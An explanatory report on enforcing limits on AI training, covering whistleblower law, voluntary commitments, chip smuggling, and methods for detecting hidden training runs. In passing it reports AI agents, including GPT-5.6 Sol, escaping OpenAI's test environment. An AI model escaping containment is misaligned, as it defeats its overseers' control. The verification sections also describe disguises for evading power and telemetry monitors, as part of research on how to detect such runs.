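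Employees could fill some of this gap if they felt free to speak. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it bans contracts that silence them. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

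Other employees have some protection. SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a crime or a breach of regulations, including a breach of SB 53. But that law may not cover reports of dangers that are legal. If an engineer outside the safety team had seen OpenAI's agents escaping and told the attorney general, the engineer might have had no protection if the escape broke no law, even though this is the sort of information a regulator most needs.

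Kwon and Casper read New York's law as having no whistleblower protections. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Voluntary promises

Before these laws existed, governments relied on voluntary promises from companies. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading developers to promise, among other things, to let outsiders test their models and to protect the models' parameters from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score how well 16 of the companies had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting parameters, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The true figure for protecting parameters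 is probably higher, because a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it publicly.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework in 2025. That compliance rate of about 60% is poor for a promise that a company could keep by posting a document on its website, and it is lower than the rate for American water permits at their worst.

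Some disputes over these promises are about when a model counts as released. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelled it experimental, and published its safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

Companies can also withdraw a promise. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world might end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. A ban is supposed to relieve this pressure by binding competitors too. But the change also shows that a company can sincerely hold such a commitment for years and still drop it under competitive pressure.

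SB 53 would not have prevented this. A developer must follow its published framework or risk a fine, but it may rewrite the framework at any time, even to drop a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The order to withdraw two models

The federal government has shown that it can act much faster than any of these laws provide for. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on 1 July. In the same period, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models before release, and had explicitly said that it did not require licensing. *The Many Open Questions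 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

For 19 days, Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, could not sell its best models. That must have cost it far more than $1 million, and the government did not have to win a lawsuit first. The episode is evidence that a state can make a large domestic company stop doing something. Anthropic could not have kept selling the models in secret.

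However, the order restricted access to finished models, not training. Anthropic must have kept the parameters, because it brought the models back in July. If the models had been open-weight, the government could not have recalled downloaded copies. Limits on release also don't prevent accidents inside a company. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. It was from the same family whose release OpenAI had agreed to limit.

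The Commerce Department also knew where to find Anthropic and which models it wanted withdrawn, because the company had announced them. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether officials could enforce rules against a group that trains a model in secret, or a company protected by a foreign government. Officials would first have to discover the secret project, and export controls would help only if the group still needed something that American law could deny it, such as chips.

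## What does the smuggling of AI chips show about enforcement?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. This is the largest test so far of whether a restriction on something AI developers need can be enforced, although it restricts sales rather than training and China's government never agreed to it.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, first required a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance levels. It tightened the limits in October 2023. Since November 2023, the requirement has also applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the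 H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports of it. In January 2026, BIS began considering sales of the much stronger H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Throughout this period, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres without breaking the law.

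The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to a "significant" amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance, which works out to about 760 H100s. A customer would need roughly ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP on that much hardware. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be sent on elsewhere.

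### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both diversions and Chinese purchases.

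Epoch AI based its estimate of chips leaving the legal supply on 12 cases alleged by prosecutors or journalists, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that capacity comes from two cases, which concern the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about 25% of diverted computing capacity had been discovered, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

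Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on its assumption that 25% of the smuggling was detected, which is an informed guess based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents implies that about 130,000 from the known cases reached China. If investigators had found only 10% of the smuggling, the same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million. If they had found 80%, the total would be about 160,000.

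The 25% also doesn't measure the share of smuggling attempts that the authorities stopped, because Epoch AI's list leaves out attempts known to have failed. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, since catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals that succeeded.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from sales inside China, multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each one sold. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and one seller told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and used a wider range for 2025. It assumed each seller sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more during the months when the H20 was banned. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips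 pass through such sellers, so it raised the total to include the rest. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The two estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because a few cases appear in both. Averaging also makes the final range narrower than either original range, so if the same mistakes affect both estimates, the true uncertainty is larger than the published range.

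Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the smuggling for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives each median in H100-equivalents, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | none |
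| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in the type of chips than in their number, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more of the newest and fastest models. The ranges overlap a great deal, but the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting sales from CNAS.

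Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. At the top of its range, they would make up most of China's total.

### Prosecutions and fines

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges. The trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

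On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao. They now allege that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). No court has ruled on this allegation. The alleged link could affect the smuggling estimates, because Epoch AI counted Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases. If some of the same servers appear in both, its list of known cases counts them twice.

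Prosecutors date the start of the scheme to about October 2023, roughly 29 months before the first charges. That is long enough for three consecutive training runs, each as long as makes economic sense. BIS put a hold on shipments to the main buyer before the case became public. But according to the indictment, some of the servers had already gone to China when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect them in December 2025, and Sun made false statements to the officer.

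Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Texas announced in December 2025, was much smaller. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they exported or tried to export. Prosecutors charged two other men and said the authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from the case as having reached China.

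Penalties for all kinds of export violations totaled about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, according to the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Indictments rose from 112 to 162. The biggest recent fines were for violations other than AI chip smuggling. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, paid BIS $95 million in 2025, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million in February 2026. Both are large American companies whose assets the government can easily reach.

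The Applied Materials fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Even a fine that large might not deter a smuggler. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at up to one and a half or two times the original price. At those prices, someone who bought $100 million of servers could make $50 million to $100 million before expenses. If the smuggler had a one-in-four chance of having to pay a $200 million fine, the average cost would be $50 million, which is no more than the profit. The real chance of paying is probably lower, because collecting money from a middleman abroad is harder than discovering that chips are missing. Prison is a further deterrent for people within reach of American courts, and the three original defendants in the Supermicro case faced up to 20 years.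 Middlemen who stay in China have little to fear, because selling the chips there is not a crime.

### The agency that enforces the controls

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 for all its work, from licences for machine tools to cases about smuggled drones. For 2026, Congress added $44 million for enforcement, bringing the total to about $235 million. The alleged Supermicro scheme alone was worth more than ten times that. BIS has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier.

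The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had roughly a dozen export control officers overseas before it began hiring more in 2026. In the 2025 fiscal year, it completed 1,840 checks on exported goods of all kinds in 73 countries. BIS credits its overseas officers with about 88% of these, which would be about 135 checks per officer. All but 54 of the checks took place after the goods had been shipped. If an officer finds at that stage that chips are missing, the check may help to catch the smuggler, but it comes too late to stop the smuggling.

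Smugglers have done well against an understaffed agency, but that may not hold for enforcement in general, since a larger agency might catch many more of them. Adding $215 million a year to the agency's budget would cost little compared with the value of the chips. But governments often pass strict rules and then underfund enforcement, and they could do the same with a limit on AI training.

### Chips that report their location

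Chips that help prove where they are could reduce the need for inspectors. A server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. The method works only if nobody can imitate the chip's reply. It also would not reveal a forbidden training run at an approved site, because it shows only where a chip is.

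The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check whether they have been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account. Its representatives never put this in writing, and Foster has an interest in the bill passing.

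The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them. She also thinks the deadlines are too long. The department would have a year to introduce the first requirement, so it might not apply until the end of 2027, and chips already in China would be unaffected.

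The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text that negotiators released on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports. As of 9 December, the House and Senate had not yet held their final votes.

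### Do the controls hold Chinese developers back?

There is strong evidence that the controls leak badly. According to Epoch AI, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, and dozens of sellers in China offered the chips fairly openly. Even when compliance is high, the smuggled share can matter. If 3% of the world's AI computing power was smuggled into China, that was enough to increase China's supply by half. Even if officials had stopped 98% of the smuggled capacity, the remaining chips, equivalent to about 13,000 H100s, could together have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven months if gathered in one place.

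Chinese developers have also obtained computing power legally. Before the April 2025 ban, China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia had also made the H800 for China and could sell it there until October 2023. The American government had allowed these sales, so they were not failures of enforcement.

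But the controls have clearly raised costs. Legal purchases of the H20 work out at about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, while H100s originally cost about $25,000 each in two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists. Even at double that price, a smuggled H100 would have been a cheaper source of raw computing power than the H20. This comparison somewhat overstates the burden, because the H20 runs finished models better than its raw speed suggests, but it helps explain why people smuggled. Buyers who paid double for smuggled chips could not easily have replaced them with Chinese ones.

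The evidence that higher costs have slowed Chinese developers is weaker. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. At the end of 2025, China had just under two million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, which was less than a tenth of the world's total. Colossus 2 alone contained 1.5 million a year later. Chinese companies would surely have bought more chips without any controls, but it is unclear how many more, because China's government restricted imports of the H20 even when they were available. A shortage can also push developers to find more efficient methods, which would offset part of the loss.

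Both readings therefore seem partly right. The controls have probably limited how much computing Chinese companies have, which is useful if the aim is to keep an American lead, but they have not come close to stopping any well-funded Chinese company from getting the chips for one large training run.

### If both governments wanted the rule

The American government has to enforce its chip controls against Chinese buyers whose own government does not regard them as criminals. China's police have no reason to investigate the sellers, and American officials can't search a data centre in Shenzhen. If both governments wanted to enforce a limit, the same sellers would risk arrest at home, and officials could question buyers and look at their accounts. Illegal production of CFC-11 continued for years under a ban that China had accepted, but it fell quickly once China's government acted against it.

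Countries caught between the United States and China, such as Singapore and Malaysia, might also behave differently if China supported enforcement. Both profit from data centres and have had to balance American demands against their trade with China. The November rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls, and this threat would be stronger if China joined in making it.

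The American government has not always put enforcement first either. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS extended its restrictions in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, then suspended the change within two months because of trade talks with China. Two governments that feared the same catastrophe would have less reason to bargain away enforcement, but each might still be lenient with its own companies if it suspected the other of doing the same.

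A limit on AI training would in one respect be harder to enforce than export controls on chips. A smuggler has to get chips past a seller, a shipper and a customs office, any of which might notice, but a developer could break a training limit using chips it had bought lawfully and already installed. By the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips from legal imports and its own factories, and American companies had far more. Stopping all smuggling would not affect those chips, so officials would need some way to find out what their owners were running on them.

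## Can inspectors detect a forbidden training run?

To verify that developers are obeying a limit on training, inspectors would have to check what the chips in declared data centres are doing and find any undeclared data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a violator has to defeat only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weaker. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at declared sites but find only 30% of hidden sites, a sensible violator would build a hidden site, and its chance of getting caught would be about 30%.

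### What is a known data centre doing?

The simplest check uses paperwork. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation they used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests comparing two estimates. The first is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they ran. The second is based on the size of the model and its training data, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion fragments, that comes to 9 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), or about 26 days on a hundred thousand H100s. If a developer declared only this model but had kept those chips training for a year, inspectors would have reason to ask what the rest of the computation was for.

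Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small mismatch proves little. The check also relies on the developer's own documents, so it would not expose a developer that had falsified them consistently.

Cloud companies have more independent records. They already log which chips each customer rents, and for how long, in order to bill them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today, and cites software that picked out AI training from such data with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. But billing records show only the largest run a customer could have carried out, not what it did. The EU would also need other governments' help to get records from the roughly three-quarters of data centres that are outside Europe.

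Inspectors who distrusted the records could repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data and code it used in between. An inspector would pick a few intervals at random, run the same steps on separate computers, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A match is good evidence that the developer trained the model as it declared.

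The inspectors would then add up the declared work and compare it with what the site's chips could have done in the same time. A hundred thousand H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. If their owner could account for 95% of that, 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month would be unexplained. At that rate, the unexplained computation would take about 20 months to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but less than a week to exceed a limit of 10^24. How large a gap inspectors could tolerate would therefore depend on the limit.

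Re-running work in this way is still only a proposed check between rival states. Inspectors would have to be sure the separate computers gave genuine results, and the developer would have to be sure they leaked nothing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order".

### Recording what goes in and out

A data centre exchanges data with the outside world through a limited number of cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes recording all of that traffic without letting inspectors read it. A device on the cables would compute a hash of the data, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The inspectors would keep the fingerprints and the operator would keep the data.

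Inspectors could later demand any piece of the data, check that it matched its fingerprint, and have a secure facility test whether the declared work would have produced it. They would need to check only a random sample. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The operator would get its own copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it could confirm that only fingerprints had left the building.

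Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software, at a small fraction of the speed of a real data centre's cables. They expect a demonstration model to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller amount for parts.

The design is also meant only to make it hard for an operator to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building unnoticed. The operator could still carry out the run inside. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, the remaining gaps would let the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the building had no other connection to the outside.

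### Listening to the power supply

A power meter requires much less cooperation. Inspectors could clamp one around a supply cable and seal it against tampering. The method relies on the chips in a large training run working in step. They all compute for a moment, which uses a lot of power, then exchange results, which uses less, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips answering users' questions (called inference) have no shared rhythm, because the questions arrive and the answers finish at different times.

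The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a program that searches for one fixed frequency soon loses it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They tested it on simulated power readings from sites where most chips were either training one large model or doing inference, with some smaller training jobs in the background.

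Using five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of the undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. No method could have done much better on the same data. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

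A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many periods and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% over the whole time that inspectors watch a site. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, three false alarms occurred. If real sites behaved like the simulated ones, inspectors watching 500 of them could expect to accuse about one innocent operator at most. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with an ambiguous finding first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a temporary halt.

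Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising a training run from the meter, and only one worked well. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But over a full day, the detection method caught at least 87% of the best-disguised runs, about half of them within the first hour. Watching for longer would hardly help catch the rest, because in nearly all of those runs the evidence did not build up over time.

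The disguise also required extra computation. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model this way on a real chip, it needed between 93% and 267% more to reach the same standard, depending on the form of disguise. The version that escaped detection most often needed 93% more. At that rate, a run that would normally take a month would take nearly two, which would give inspectors more time to notice it by other means. But the test model had only 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model. The operator might also find a disguise that needs less computation than those the study tried.

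The bigger uncertainty is whether real data centres resemble the simulation. Its model of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their own model of inference and have not checked it against real readings. They plan to test the method on a real multi-chip system but do not yet have the equipment. Some lawful work also has a regular rhythm, which could cause more false alarms.

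The meter can detect training but can't reliably measure the size of the run, which is a further problem for any rule with a compute threshold. If the law allows a site to fine-tune models or do small training runs, the meter will detect those too. It would be most useful at sites whose owners have declared that they do no training.

### Readings from the chips themselves

Nvidia's chips already report measurements such as power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 jobs on real chips. The program they built from the data could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the model or its training data.

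They then played both developer and inspector for five rounds, inventing 20 families of disguise and improving the inspector's program after each round. In the last round, the "developer" could study the program, which then caught only 6% of the runs that used the most successful trick. After learning from some of these tricks, the program caught between 43% and 87% of the runs that used similar tricks it had not seen. It caught nearly all the disguised runs that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because a large training run needs thousands, but no test used more than eight chips together.

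The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that contained no training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment at a site with 10,000 chips doing permitted work, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across the whole site.

Unlike the power-metering study, this experiment used real hardware, but it assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings. An owner who controls the software could send false ones. Preventing that would require protected hardware and signed messages, which Rahman and Tajdari leave for others to build. Cloud companies control the machines that their customers rent, so they could use such a program without waiting for new chips.

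### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

None of these methods helps with data centres that inspectors do not know about, but satellites could find some of them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for cooling equipment in ordinary images and for waste heat in infrared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan its visits. But an image of a large, hot building does not show which chips are inside, and Baker and colleagues would use satellites only to supplement stronger methods.

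Electricity demand has a similar weakness. Colossus 2 would be hard to miss, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above ten megawatts in 2023, when most data centre power went to work other than AI. Inspectors who checked every site of that size would spend much of their time on ordinary business computers.

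Scher and Thiergart therefore think tracking the chips is more reliable. Owners would declare their chips, inspectors would count them, and cameras would show if any left the building. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so officials could add new chips to a chip registry, an official record of who holds AI chips and where, before they were sold. If chips later went missing from a declared site, that would be a clue that a hidden site existed.

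President Biden's 2023 order included a rough version of this idea. It required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster half that size would have been exempt, although it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

A chip registry would have to be almost complete to support a strict ban. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the registry missed 1% of them, anyone who gathered those 200,000 in one place could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The first version would certainly have gaps, since it would have to include chips that smugglers have already sold.

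Customs and bank records could help fill the gaps. 5,000 H100s would cost $125 million at their original price of about $25,000 each, and a payment of that size leaves traces. American banks already have to report suspicious transactions. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in the early 2010s in which one such report exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. Like the registry, though, these records are better evidence that somebody has bought chips than of where the chips are now.

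Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by visiting data centres in person, if they know where to go and the host lets them in. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could begin immediately because they need no new technology.

A whistleblower could tell inspectors where to look. In the United States, people who report securities fraud can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. The same percentages would be a weaker incentive under California's SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million. A whistleblower would receive at most $300,000, probably less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year.

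Researchers disagree about how far to rely on insiders. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and interviews to work well, while Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Insiders kept Volkswagen's fraud and the Soviet weapons programme secret for years, which supports the more cautious view. Regular private interviews, which Wasil and colleagues recommend, might help employees who are willing to talk but afraid to come forward on their own.

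Training spread over many small sites would weaken any rule based only on the size of a single cluster. To address this, researchers usually propose combining chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections.

### How soon, and at what cost to secrecy?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives perhaps the clearest timetable. It concludes that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner. This estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in training methods and the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies.

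| | Available now | Would take longer | Ways to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Secure features inside chips and devices attached to them | Automated tests that release only a result |
| Scher and Thiergart | Visits, chip counts and cameras | Most technical methods, after years of development | Sealed devices beside the chips, or limits on the data flowing between them |
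| Harack and colleagues | Satellite images and intelligence work, for a broad picture | Reliable checks on data-centre computing | A neutral data centre that both sides build and guard |
| Erben and colleagues | Cross-checks of developers' figures, and whistleblower protection | Records from foreign cloud companies, and monitoring inside chips | Cloud records that show usage but not the models |

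The four reports broadly agree that people can start checking soon and that the technical methods need more work. Their contributors know the subject well, but the field is small and the same people worked on several of the reports, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four independent groups. Scher and Miles Brundage both contributed to Harack and colleagues' report. Brundage also worked on Baker and colleagues' report, and Baker wrote the power-metering study with two others.

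Monitoring equipment would take much longer to build into chips than to install outside them. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that can enforce rules, and another four years before enough of them are in use. A treaty that took effect next year would therefore have to rely on people, paperwork and perhaps simple meters.

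Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. If a government lets inspectors visit its data centres, read the code and question the staff, they can learn a great deal without special devices. But inspectors might also steal a model worth billions of dollars or learn how the armed forces use AI, so the governments most worried about spying are likely to insist on devices that do not yet exist.

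Harack and colleagues try to avoid this choice by proposing a neutral data centre. An operator would send its encrypted data there, the computers would test whether the work had followed the rules, and only the result would leave. Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of confidential computing, so a test with a friendly company is weak evidence that the method would withstand a hostile state.

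Inspectors may not need to see the code or any of the other work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128 and restricting how much data can flow between the groups. The connections would be wide enough to carry answers to users but too narrow for efficient large-scale training. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and keep watching them. The operator would lose the option of using the same chips for training later, so this would suit sites that only run finished models.

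### Should the limit apply to computation or capability?

Inspectors can count chips, hours and electricity, but people who want to limit AI are mainly worried about what the models can do. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between computation and ability has weakened. Developers now improve their models in many ways after the main training run, and a model can also give better answers if it does more computation while answering. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years.

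Erben and colleagues still consider computation the best available measure, partly because outsiders can check it. They recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather than to mark a fixed level of danger. That would work for a law that requires safety tests, but less well for a ban on a particular ability, because officials would have to keep lowering the threshold.

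On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting capability more directly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

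Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. The model gives a probability to each word that might come next, and its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. If a model gave two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be the square root of their product, which is 1/4, and the perplexity would be 4.

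Perplexity is attractive to an inspector because it tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computation and data, whereas scores on particular tests can jump. An inspector could also choose a secret text and measure a model's perplexity on it without seeing the parameters. But a limit on perplexity could not stop a run before it started, because there would be no model to test. Inspectors would have to test saved copies of the model during training.

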